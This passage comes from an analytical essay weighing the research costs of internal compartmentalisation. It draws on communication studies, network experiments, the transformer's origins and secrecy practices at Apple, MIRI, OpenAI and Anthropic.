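Here the development engineers gained most from talking to colleagues outside their project, while research projects did worse when they talked more with other divisions. These results do not fit what critics of compartments expect, which is that barriers between colleagues hurt research more than engineering. Allen and colleagues suggest that technical service staff were interrupting the researchers to ask for help. How evenly people talked within the project seemed to matter for research. Projects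 where one or two members dominated performed worse, with a correlation of −0.50.

The study is still weak evidence in favor of compartments. With only 14 projects, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53 to pass the usual two-sided statistical test, so chance could explain even the −0.50 correlation, and the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from conversation. Projects in trouble may also ask more people for help, which would make talking look harmful. Above all, the company let everyone in the laboratory talk to everyone else. A researcher who seldom consulted another division could still call someone there when she was stuck, so the study can't show what would have happened if a rule had stopped her.

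In 1979, Allen, Tushman and Lee reported on the same laboratory's contacts outside the company and found the opposite difference between research and development. Research projects performed better when their members had wide contacts with outside colleagues, while development projects performed better when they left such contacts to a few gatekeepers, who followed outside work for the rest. A likely reason is that scientists in the same field share problems and vocabulary wherever they work, but development engineers define their problems in terms of their own company's products, so outside advice is of little use to them until someone who understands both sides translates it.

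The Skunk Works fits the pattern for development. Denys Overholser acted as its gatekeeper for Ufimtsev's theory, and one reader was enough because the group had a definite problem and he knew what it was. If the 1979 result holds more widely, a research group that relied on one such reader would lose more, so the success of closed engineering teams is a poor guide to how closed research teams would do. External secrecy still lets scientists read, but it stops them from describing their own unsolved problems to outsiders, which is often how they get useful answers.

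All of this comes from one company with a fairly mature technology, and Allen and colleagues themselves warned against generalizing too far.

### Counting the conversations that compartments remove

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 150 researchers form 11,175 pairs. Dividing them into ten compartments of 15 leaves 105 pairs in each, or 1,050 in total, about 9 percent of the original number.

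| Arrangement of 150 people | Pairs who can talk freely | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 11,175 | 100% |
| 2 groups of 75 | 5,550 | 50% |
| 5 groups of 30 | 2,175 | 19% |
| 10 groups of 15 | 1,050 | 9% |
| 30 groups of 5 | 300 | 3% |

Ten compartments would not necessarily destroy 91 percent of the laboratory's output, because most pairs of colleagues have little to tell each other. If each researcher needs to talk to five others, only 375 pairs matter. If the work also divides cleanly and the manager knows who needs whom, all 375 can stay within the compartments and the walls do no harm. This is roughly the situation of engineers who can design a wing knowing nothing about its coating except the weight.

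A manager who doesn't know who needs whom and divides people at random will separate about 340 of the 375 useful pairs. A manager who gets four-fifths of the useful pairs right will separate 75. The damage therefore depends much more on how well anyone can predict the useful conversations than on how many pairs the compartments separate. These predictions are hardest to make in exploratory research.

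A few gatekeepers can repair much of the damage. If one person in each of the ten compartments may talk to the other nine gatekeepers, that adds only 45 pairs, for a total of 1,095, and a fact can now get from any researcher to any other in at most three conversations. This works only if each gatekeeper recognizes what is worth passing on, which the Army failed to do with the danger at Oak Ridge.

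### Could walls preserve a variety of ideas?

Some also argue that too much communication harms research. Suppose hikers in thick fog are looking for the highest peak in a mountain range. Each can feel only the slope underfoot, so each climbs until the ground stops rising, often on a minor summit. If they have radios and one reports a fairly high summit, the others abandon their own hills and walk to it, and nobody finds the highest peak. Researchers call such a problem "rugged" because it has many solutions that look best until somebody tries something quite different.

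According to *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014), David Lazer and Allan Friedman ran a computer simulation in which equally able agents worked on the same moderately rugged problem and shared their solutions through various networks. In some networks information could reach everyone in a few steps, and in others it needed many. The faster networks spread good solutions sooner, but the slower ones did better in the long run because their members kept exploring different options.

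Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result with people. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, they ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched for oil on a hidden map and could see where their neighbors in the network had drilled. The faster networks did better, even though the problem had the features that were supposed to favor slow ones. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* points out that the faster networks had higher average earnings, but that the networks did not differ significantly in how likely they were to succeed. A laboratory trying to prove a theorem needs only one person to find the proof, so a network that raises average performance may not help it.

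Part of the disagreement may come from differences in whom people copy. In the simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, slow networks performed better when everyone copied the most successful person they could see, while fast networks performed better when people followed the most common choice around them. Following the majority spreads solutions more slowly, so the group already had some protection against settling too early.

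The strongest experimental support for slower communication comes from a study of people with relevant skills. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) recruited 180 data scientists and statisticians to build predictive models from complex data. In one task, participants had to predict a large company's weekly sales using any combination of 14 variables, which gives 16,384 possible models. In each of eight trials, two groups started from the same models and worked for 15 rounds. Members of one group could see the group's four best solutions, while members of the other could see only the solutions of their four nearest neighbors.

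After one round, the average solution was 69 percent better in the fully connected groups than in the sparse groups. By the end, the sparse groups were ahead in all eight trials, and their best solutions were on average 20 percent better. If the networks made no difference, one side or the other would win all eight trials only about once in 128 times. Only the sparse groups ever found the best possible model, which they did in four trials. Both kinds of group explored equally often, but members of the sparse groups explored from more varied starting points.

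The result may depend on the experiment's rules. Participants could copy a solution but not discuss it, and the software returned them to their old model whenever a new one scored worse. This made it easy to get stuck on a model that small changes couldn't improve, even if a better one existed. However, Brackbill and Centola found the same pattern in simulations that allowed some moves to worse models. Participants could earn at most $10, so the experiment also can't show how people behave over months of work that they care about.

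### Partial isolation and compartments

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested whether isolation helps people produce inventions that build on earlier ones. Participants tried to make a virtual remedy for a virus. According to *Collective minds*, which reviews the experiment, six people worked either together throughout (fully connected) or in three pairs that exchanged members twice (partly connected). ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that 58 percent of participants in the partly connected groups reached the most complex innovations, while nobody in the fully connected groups did.

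Derex and Boyd's pairs could develop different remedies because they did not see everything the others were doing. Exchanging members was just as important because it let people combine what separate pairs had found. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of such work, similarly concludes that too many connections reduce variety and too few prevent people from combining their discoveries.

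The sparse networks in these experiments were much more open than a set of compartments. In Brackbill and Centola's groups of ten, 20 of the 45 pairs could see each other's work directly, and a good solution could reach everyone in three steps. The network only slowed the spread of information, whereas need-to-know rules are meant to stop it, sometimes permanently.

Compartments may not even preserve variety very well. In *Facts and Figuring (2014)*, groups played a detective game, collecting facts and proposing theories. Groups made up of tight clusters performed best overall and were better at collecting facts, because their members repeated fewer of each other's searches. But they came up with fewer distinct theories than groups whose connections were more spread out. A compartment is a tight cluster, so its members may quickly agree on a theory while having no contact with anyone who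 holds a different one.

This evidence supports separating teams for a while and then letting them compare results. *Collective cognition* describes an experiment in which people who influenced each other only intermittently still got the benefits of constant contact. Something similar happened in the stealth program, partly by accident, when DARPA managers who could see both rivals' work hinted to Northrop about Lockheed's flying wing. Complete separation would have preserved the variety of approaches but prevented that exchange.

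### Copying and collaborating

Researchers collaborate as well as copy each other's best results. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, separate the two in a simulation that explains much of the conflict between the earlier findings. Sixteen agents search a rugged landscape of possible solutions. Each has one of a hundred skills, which lets it see some distant solutions that the others can't. An agent that copies jumps to its best neighbor's solution if that is better than anything it can see. An agent that collaborates stays where it is and learns what its neighbors would see from there.

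When agents only copied, those connected in a line did better than those who were all connected to each other. On complex problems, the best solution from a fully connected group of copiers was worse than the best from sixteen agents working alone. When agents only collaborated, the fully connected group beat both the line and the solitary agents. But without copying, the average agent lagged behind because the rest of the group never adopted the best solution. Fully connected groups could both find good solutions and spread them by collaborating first and copying later.

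The distinction between copying and collaboration makes the case against compartments stronger than the earlier experiments suggest. Outsiders can copy a compartment's results from a written summary. To collaborate, a colleague has to see the unsolved problem itself, which need-to-know rules usually forbid because she has no obvious need to see it. If the simulation is right, compartments still allow copying, which benefits least from a dense network, but prevent collaboration, which benefits most.

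The simulation makes collaboration look better than it is in practice. Agents get accurate advice from all their neighbors without taking up their time, while real colleagues misunderstand problems and have their own work to do. The researchers in Allen and colleagues' laboratory may have suffered from constant requests for help, which the simulation leaves out. Nobody seems to have run the decisive experiment, in which skilled teams work on hard research problems for months, some divided into compartments and some not.

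### Small teams

One more possible defense of compartments is that they create small teams. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported that small teams tend to produce more disruptive work than large ones, based on more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Their measure of disruption looks at how later authors cite a paper. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The score is

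(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

and runs from −1 to 1. If *a* is 30, *b* is 10 and *c* is 60, the paper scores 0.2. A high score means that later authors treat the paper as a new starting point and no longer cite the work it came from.

Critics have since argued that the score changes for reasons unrelated to disruption. Modern papers have longer reference lists, which tends to raise *c*. If *c* rises from 60 to 160 in the example, the score halves to 0.1, even though no one's opinion of the paper has changed. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) reports regressions in which scores for papers fell by about 0.15 to 0.17 between 1945 and 1960 alone. Some researchers take such falls as a sign that science has become less original. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli attribute them to changing citation habits, and warn that this makes it hard to relate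 disruption to anything else that changed over the same decades, including team size.

Wu, Wang and Evans found that the same people did more disruptive work in smaller teams, so the pattern isn't only due to different kinds of scientists joining small and large teams. But if people joined larger teams later in their careers, the drift in the score could still explain some of the result.

Even if small teams are better at disruptive work, dividing 150 researchers into ten compartments might not make their work more disruptive. The small teams that Wu, Wang and Evans studied mostly worked in open science, where members could consult anyone and read other teams' published work.

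## How does machine learning research differ from building an aircraft?

The engineers who designed the F-117 had a few numerical targets and a theory of roughly how to reach them. Machine learning researchers looking for a new method usually have neither. They are less able to predict which colleagues they will need, so secrecy among them is likely to do more harm. But AI companies also put a great deal of effort into training very large models by known methods, which is closer to what Lockheed did.

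The table compares the F-117 with both kinds of AI work on six features that affect how much a compartment costs.

| Feature | F-117 | Search for new methods | Training a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Three guaranteed numbers | A broad aim | A budget and target scores |
| Theory | Predicts radar echoes | Rarely predicts what will work | Predicts overall performance fairly well |
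| Tests | Clear | Fast on small models, but sometimes misleading | Clear, but slow and expensive |
| Division into parts | Fairly clean | Parts interact | Model and computers depend on each other |
| Shared code and computers | Few | Many, though some teams need only one machine | Nearly everything |
| Source of ideas | Open literature, searched for a known problem | Literature and chance conversations | Mostly known methods |

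### Specifications and theory

The F-117's specification ran to 62 pages, but according to Nicolai, Lockheed guaranteed only three things: the radar cross-section, the accuracy of the weapons, and the mission radius, which is how far the aircraft could fly to a target and still get home. The less critical requirements were only goals.

Numerical specifications make need-to-know workable in aircraft design. Once somebody has calculated how much fuel the mission radius requires, an engineer can design the tank from a weight, a volume and a position. A researcher who wants language models to learn more from less text has no such specifications. She can measure whether a change helps, but a manager can't tell from her goal whose advice she will need.

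Lockheed also had physics it could trust, thanks partly to Ufimtsev. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of training text and the computing power used. Scaling laws are good enough for planning an expensive training run, but they describe existing methods, so researchers can't use them to choose which new method to try.

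Scaling laws can also be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published one that favored increasing the size of models faster than the amount of training text. Because OpenAI had published the formula, researchers at DeepMind, a rival, could correct it. They found in 2022 that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the correction cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 models, if developers had been following the old rule. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models that Kaplan's group had tested.

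### Fast tests and their limits

Lockheed settled arguments with measurements on a radar range, and small machine learning experiments can be even quicker. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half in less than two years. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and beat the human record by 2 percent in a related contest that counts training steps. A team with a test like this can learn a lot without consulting outsiders, so it would lose little by working in a compartment.

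But results on small models may not hold for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so anyone who tried only the easy target would have underestimated its advantage. Other improvements help less as models grow. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has warned that some of its tricks probably won't work on larger models, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' paper. A researcher cut off from the people who train large models might drop a very good idea or spend months on a useless one.

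### Dividing the work

Aircraft designers can divide a problem by weight. Nicolai recommends turning the cost target into a weight budget at the start and checking it daily. If the wing and tail teams each save ten pounds, the aircraft is twenty pounds lighter, and neither team has to know how the other did it.

Improvements to a language model don't combine so neatly. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computing power several well-known changes each saved. Multiplied together, the separate savings came to a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes at once reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 7.9. A researcher who isn't cleared to see the latest version of a model, and so tests her idea on an old one, could badly misjudge how much the idea would improve the latest version.

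Separating some teams would do less damage than separating others. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven model designs and seven collections of text, which represented the years 2019 to 2025. The separate effects of design and text, added together, explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores, so the two hardly interacted. A company could probably separate the people who prepare text from the people who design models without much harm to its research. Dr. Chen, the imaginary data researcher in the RAND report, might manage quite well with a summary of the secret training recipe. However, all the models in the study were tiny by commercial standards.

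Work on the largest models is harder to divide. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* recounts that OpenAI's researchers settled details of the model's structure with the teams that ran the computers. During training, a rare fault in a basic function for adding numbers produced wrong results without any obvious failure, and staff took a long time to trace it. Nobody could have known in advance who would need to see that function. Sharing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the fault, though. The speedrun's code is public, yet its human contributors didn't notice for months that one of the program's settings had no effect, and it was an AI agent that found the bug.

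Computing power is also shared, but small teams can do more with a little of it than one might expect. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, the chips used in the speedrun. These fit in one machine, which a closed team could have to itself. Other innovations, such as ways of spreading a model over thousands of chips, take little total computation but require many chips at once, so a compartment working on them would have to borrow the company's cluster and deal with the people who run it. Barnett counted only published experiments. Including the failed ones would raise the requirements, which have already been more than doubling every year.

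### Where the ideas come from

Most of the methods in an AI model come from outside the company that built it. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett cataloged for DeepSeek-V3, and that share may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. In the speedrun, METR found that methods taken straight from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted methods made it a further 3.0 times as fast, and new inventions a further 1.6 times.

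Lockheed also got its theory of edges from outside, through one person who read it, but Allen, Tushman and Lee's results suggest that research groups need wider outside contacts than that.

Conversation inside a company matters too, and the transformer is the best-known example. Older language models, called LSTMs, read a sentence one word at a time and carried a memory forward. The transformer lets every word draw on every other word at once, through a mechanism called self-attention, and this suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Jakob Uszkoreit, who worked on answering questions in Google search, began developing the idea around 2014. He and some colleagues published an early version in 2016, but the others wanted to use it in Google's products and not take it further. He had to find new collaborators. By the authors' own recollections, this is how they came together:

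| Researcher | Place in Google | Route to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Search questions | Proposed self-attention |
| Illia Polosukhin | Search questions | Complained over lunch that existing methods were too slow, and Uszkoreit suggested his idea |
| Ashish Vaswani | Google Brain, a deep learning group in the next building | Heard about the idea while looking for a big project |
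| Niki Parmar | Search | Worked with Uszkoreit on variants of the model |
| Llion Jones | Polosukhin's team | Heard about self-attention from a colleague |
| Łukasz Kaiser and his intern, Aidan Gomez | Google Brain | Merged their own project with it |
| Noam Shazeer | Google Brain | Overheard a conversation in a corridor |

*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, lists three authors at Google Brain, three at Google Research and one at the University of Toronto. The eighth author, Illia Polosukhin, had already left Google to start a company.

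Before Shazeer joined, the team's model had matched the best LSTMs but not beaten them. He wrote his own version of the code, and the results soon passed every competitor. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, he recalls hearing colleagues in the hallway say they should replace LSTMs with attention, and answering "Heck yeah!" He has named Vaswani and Parmar as the colleagues he heard, while *Transformers*, a Financial Times history of the idea, names Uszkoreit and Vaswani.

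### Would a compartment have prevented the transformer?

A strict need-to-know rule would have kept Shazeer out, because his work didn't require him to know about the project and nobody on it had thought to ask him. Vaswani, Kaiser and Gomez would also have struggled to learn of an idea that began elsewhere in the company.

Perimeter security would have allowed all of these meetings, because they took place inside Google, but government-style vetting might have prevented some of them. The United States generally gives security clearances only to citizens, and six of the eight authors were born abroad. Gomez was an undergraduate in an internship meant for doctoral students.

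"Prevented" is probably too strong. Uszkoreit had already published on self-attention, and Kaiser and Gomez were independently looking for a replacement for the old designs, so someone would likely have built a transformer within a few years. The team also didn't need much equipment, since it trained all its models on one machine with eight chips. A closed team could have afforded the same experiments, but without Shazeer it would have lacked the skill to make them work.

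The story is also subject to selection bias, because it is a famous success and nobody has written a history of the corridor conversations at Google that led nowhere. And free discussion did not make Google quick to exploit what its staff had found. Around the time the paper came out, Shazeer proposed replacing the company's search index with a huge transformer, which even Kaiser thought ridiculous. OpenAI's researchers read the paper and built the first GPT models.

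### A few large ideas or many small ones?

If progress depends on rare ideas as important as the transformer, one lost conversation could be very expensive. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which methods were responsible, and could account for a factor of about 3,360:

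352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes included a factor of 2.6. Because the factors multiply, it is fair to compare them by their logarithms, and on that scale the first two changes make up 88 percent of the gain.

However, the figure of 352 is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and commercial models have many thousands of times more. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated its results across about five orders of magnitude of computing power.

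The speedrun gives the opposite impression. METR classified the idea behind each record as shallow, moderate or deep, according to how original it was. The shallow and moderate ideas together made training 21 times as fast, and the deep ones added a further factor of only about 1.5, for a total of 31. But the contest fixes the training text and restricts the size of the model, so it leaves little room for a change as big as the transformer. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds no speedrun record whose benefit clearly grows with scale.

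Better text may matter more than either. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that improved training data explains most of what people credit to algorithms. Patel and Han's experiment supports this for small models, with a 12-fold gain from text between 2019 and 2025 and a 3.7-fold gain from model design. They warn that their measure undervalues design, because many design changes mainly helped by making much larger training runs possible. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* instead attributes much of the apparent gain from better data to using more text and repeating it less. It includes a guess that better quality alone was worth a factor of two to four.

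These findings are compatible if rare large ideas account for most of the progress over a decade, while small improvements and better text account for most of it in an ordinary year. The two kinds of progress have different implications for secrecy:

- **Large ideas.** Most compartments would do no harm in most years, and a company could go on believing that its walls cost nothing until one of them separated an Uszkoreit from a Shazeer. It might never find out. A thief would need only one or two secrets.
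- **Small improvements.** Separate teams can find these, and managers would notice if the rate fell. A thief would have to steal dozens of them, which compartments make harder. But somebody still has to combine the improvements, and that person needs to see them all.

Methods of any kind may matter less than computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to computing power. If they are right, the cases for and against compartments are both weaker, because the secrets that compartments protect would be worth less, and a company whose research they slowed could make up some of the loss by buying more chips. The finding applies less to smaller models, where some developers used computing power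 up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Some of the gains attributed to computing power also depended on the methods Patel and Han describe, which made such large training runs possible.

### The case for closed teams

Much frontier AI work is difficult engineering toward a measurable target rather than a search for new ideas. The staff on a large training run know their budget, can use a scaling law to predict performance, and are already familiar with most of their methods. The speedrun suggests how much such work can achieve, since most of its gains came from ideas that METR did not consider deep.

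Familiar work also needs fewer people. Weights & Biases reports that after GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have retrained its older model GPT-4 with a far smaller team. A small group with a clear target, its own machines and a manager who can make decisions closely matches what Kelly Johnson asked for. Such a group could hide its work from the rest of the company without losing much.

People working on a secret training run would still have to talk to one another. GPT-4.5's designers needed the engineers who ran the computers, just as Lockheed's designers needed the workers on the shop floor. The Lockheed comparison therefore supports keeping a training run secret from outsiders much better than it supports keeping secrets among the people working on it.

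### What a departing employee can carry

An aircraft is hard to copy because much of the knowledge needed to build it isn't in the drawings. Someone who stole the A-12's drawings would still have needed titanium, new tools to cut it, and the knowledge that Burbank's summer water ruined the welds. Workers also get better with practice. Nicolai gives an "80 percent" learning curve for aluminum airframes, which means that each time the number built doubles, the cost of building one more falls by a fifth. After six doublings, the 64th airframe costs about a quarter as much as the first, so a rival starting from stolen drawings would have much higher costs than an experienced builder.

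A machine learning idea can be much smaller than an aircraft design. The Chinchilla correction fits in a sentence: as computing power grows, the size of the model and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code can convey some methods. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Shazeer learned the central idea of the transformer from a remark in a corridor, and a spy could have learned it the same way.

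A machine learning idea can fit in a sentence, but a thief would still have to make it work. Uszkoreit's team had the idea of self-attention well before its model could beat an LSTM. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that AI agents struggled to reproduce speedrun records even with hints about what had changed. This difficulty gives a lab some protection against theft, but probably less than it used to. A year later, agents run by Prime Intellect were setting records of their own, so a thief may soon need much less skill to turn a stolen idea into working code.

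People with the skill also change jobs. All eight of the transformer's authors eventually left Google. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the team from his startup, and that in June 2026 he announced he was leaving again, this time for OpenAI. Compartments can limit what a departing researcher knows about other people's work, but she will still remember her own.

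This makes the choice harder for an AI company than it was for Lockheed. A short, general idea is easy to steal, but a colleague on another team can also pick it up and improve it. Compartmentalizing such ideas therefore offers the most protection but is also likely to do the most damage to research.

### Which AI work resembles the Skunk Works

Training a large model by known methods most closely resembles the Skunk Works' projects, as does work with a fixed and trustworthy test, such as filtering training text or making a program run faster on a given chip. A closed team can do these jobs well if its members share everything with each other.

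Searching for new model designs and training methods is quite different from building an aircraft, and so is deciding which small experiments deserve a large run. Both depend on advice from people nobody can identify in advance, and the Skunk Works aircraft provide little evidence that researchers can do such work just as well when information is compartmentalized.

A company could try to apply different rules to research and engineering, but it would have to tell them apart in time. The researchers who developed the transformer were trying to improve search and translation, and Google's senior managers saw the result as one more interesting AI project. A security officer in 2016 might reasonably have classed the work as engineering.

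## How have secretive AI research groups fared?

Closed AI groups have made major discoveries, most clearly in the mathematics that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, produced in 2026. But hiding work from outsiders has made it harder for at least one company to hire. The evidence about secrecy between colleagues is much weaker. It consists mainly of complaints from people who worked under such secrecy, and nobody seems to have measured how much it slows research.

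| Organization | Hidden from outsiders | Hidden from colleagues | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, until December 2016 | All AI research | Little public evidence | Trouble recruiting |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from 2018 | Most new results | Some projects, by one former researcher's account | Freer thinking at first, then slow progress |
| OpenAI | Training methods | Sensitive projects | Frustration and slower collaboration |
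| Anthropic | Training methods | Individual efficiency gains | None known |
| Google DeepMind | Some papers, for six months | Little public evidence | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence | Nearly everything | Little public evidence | Too little public work to judge |

### Apple's ban on publishing

Until late 2016 Apple did not let its AI researchers publish, because their findings might end up in future products. Fortune (2016) reports that the ban made it harder for the company to attract top talent and made some people doubt that Apple was at the cutting edge. Apple's staff attended the main AI conferences but kept a low profile. Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called Apple "off the scale in terms of secrecy" (reprinted in Cult of Mac).

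In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research, announced that the company's researchers could publish. *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (SiliconANGLE, 2016) reports that he wanted to attract and keep talented people. Apple remained wary, though. Salakhutdinov described its work at an invitation-only meeting, and Quartz reporters had to obtain the slides, according to *Apple's covert machine learning strategy takes a step out of the shadows* (Feldman, 2016).

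Apple's decision to start publishing its AI research is better evidence than its critics' remarks, because the company gave up secrecy it valued. Yann LeCun, for instance, told Business Insider (*Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*) that Apple's closed approach could hinder its hiring, but he ran AI research at Facebook, which was competing for the same people. Still, 9to5Mac gives a plausible explanation, which is that many researchers felt they would no longer belong to the scientific community if they could not share their work.

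Apple's recruiting may also have suffered because it collected less data about its customers than its rivals did. Cult of Mac mentions reports that this put off some AI students. Apple's hiring after it lifted the ban is a crude test of how much secrecy mattered. Within two and a half years it had hired John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI, and Ian Goodfellow, who had invented a well-known method of generating images. But Apple could also offer them a great deal of money. In 2025, more than eight years after lifting the ban, it had to postpone a long-promised AI upgrade to Siri, its assistant. The ban probably did hurt recruiting, but Apple's later troubles in AI must have had other causes.

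### An institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how to keep AI systems that are smarter than people from causing a catastrophe. Its research was much more exploratory than most industrial work. In MIRI's *2018 update*, Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, called it "blue sky" research aimed at "deconfusion", which means working on a subject until people can think about it without accidentally talking nonsense. He also announced that most of this research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless the staff decided to release them.

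Soares thought secrecy would speed up the work by making researchers less afraid to pursue ideas that could prove dangerous. An idea for making AI safer might also help somebody make it more powerful, perhaps five or ten years later, and nobody could tell in advance which ideas would. Researchers who worried about this avoided whole lines of thought. When the institute held retreats at which everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, they reported that they could think more freely. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether to publish it.

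MIRI became more secretive toward outsiders partly so that its researchers would talk more among themselves. Cost passing frees researchers from a manager's refusal, whereas MIRI's policy was meant to free them from their own fear of doing harm. The policy could help only researchers who had that fear, and the evidence that it did help them was their own impression.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would make it harder to recruit researchers and judge their ability, to get useful criticism from visitors and outside scholars, and to raise money. He still predicted "a significant net speed-up". About six months later, his fears about hiring looked exaggerated. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that research had "continued apace", three research staff had joined since the 2017 fundraiser, and the institute would most likely reach six to eight hires by the end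 of 2019.

The research went less well. In 2018 Soares wrote of the new directions that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In December 2020 the institute reported limited progress on them, and its leaders began looking for more promising approaches. The institute turned mainly to policy and public outreach with the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, criticized its secrecy in a 2021 essay. She recalled that researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. If she is right, the institute already compartmentalized its research before it announced its policy, and it relied on one person to guess which researchers needed to talk to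 each other. But she left too early to describe how the institute worked after 2018.

Secrecy was probably not the main reason the research stalled. The problems were extremely hard, and the institute's leaders became pessimistic about technical work on AI safety in general, including other people's published work. Two or three years is also a short time for such research. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical method. But secrecy did make the failure hard to learn from. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute pursued a bad idea for too long or dropped a good one too soon, and somebody else may now be trying the same thing.

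### Tents at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarizes the changes as stricter controls on sensitive information and more vetting of staff. They include a form of compartmentalization that employees call "information tenting", in which only people whom the company has "read in" to a project may see or discuss it.

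City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the tents separate even senior staff from one another, and that teams develop some sensitive projects on isolated computers with no internet connection. It says the system has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. This is the most direct testimony about compartments at a leading AI company, but it doesn't measure their effect, and people who lose access have more reason to complain to a journalist than people who enjoy fewer interruptions. One insider told the Financial Times that employees at first had access to everything or nothing, and that the company later became better at giving people access to only what they needed. Some of the early frustration may have come from clumsy rules.

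OpenAI developed at least one very influential model, o1, under these conditions. The Decoder reports that staff working on the model, code-named "Strawberry", could discuss it only with people who had access. OpenAI trained o1 to reason through a problem at length before answering, and other leading companies soon adopted the approach. Compartments evidently didn't stop OpenAI from developing o1, but the central idea probably came before the strictest rules, as it had with stealth. Reuters had described an early stage of the project in November 2023, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* dates the start of the security effort to 2024.

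The rules didn't protect OpenAI's lead for long either. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. OpenAI accused it of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If the accusation is right, compartments could not have helped, because DeepSeek got the information through a product anyone could use. By several accounts, DeepSeek's release still led OpenAI to speed up its clampdown. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to one incident. Both may be true, since the effort had begun the year before.

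### Seventeen people and seven weeks

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, described work inside the company in more detail in *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay he published after leaving in 2025. About eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing and a product manager took Codex from the first line of code to its launch in seven weeks. The small staff and fast pace resembled those of Kelly Johnson's Skunk Works. The team also adapted a model that OpenAI had already trained, much as the U-2 used an existing engine.

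French-Owen describes a secretive company where he could not tell outsiders much about his work, and where employees' access to chat workspaces depended on their group. But when his team needed experienced people from ChatGPT, it asked their managers and had two of them the next day. At the Skunk Works, a new employee waited three to six months on average for a clearance. Secrecy does much less harm when a team can bring someone in overnight than when it takes half a year, even if the same number of people are kept out.

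French-Owen also recalls three or four separate prototypes of Codex before the company chose to launch one. He attributes this duplication to OpenAI's habit of letting people start projects without asking permission, though critics of compartmentalization might blame secrecy. Because Codex was mostly product development, its speed is weak evidence of how well a closed team would find new methods.

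### Other companies' rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shares the kind of idea that is easiest to steal only with people who need to know it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the company limits how many people know about each "compute multiplier", a method that gets more performance from the same computing power. There is no public evidence of how much this hinders the company's research. It could hinder it a lot, because such methods interact.

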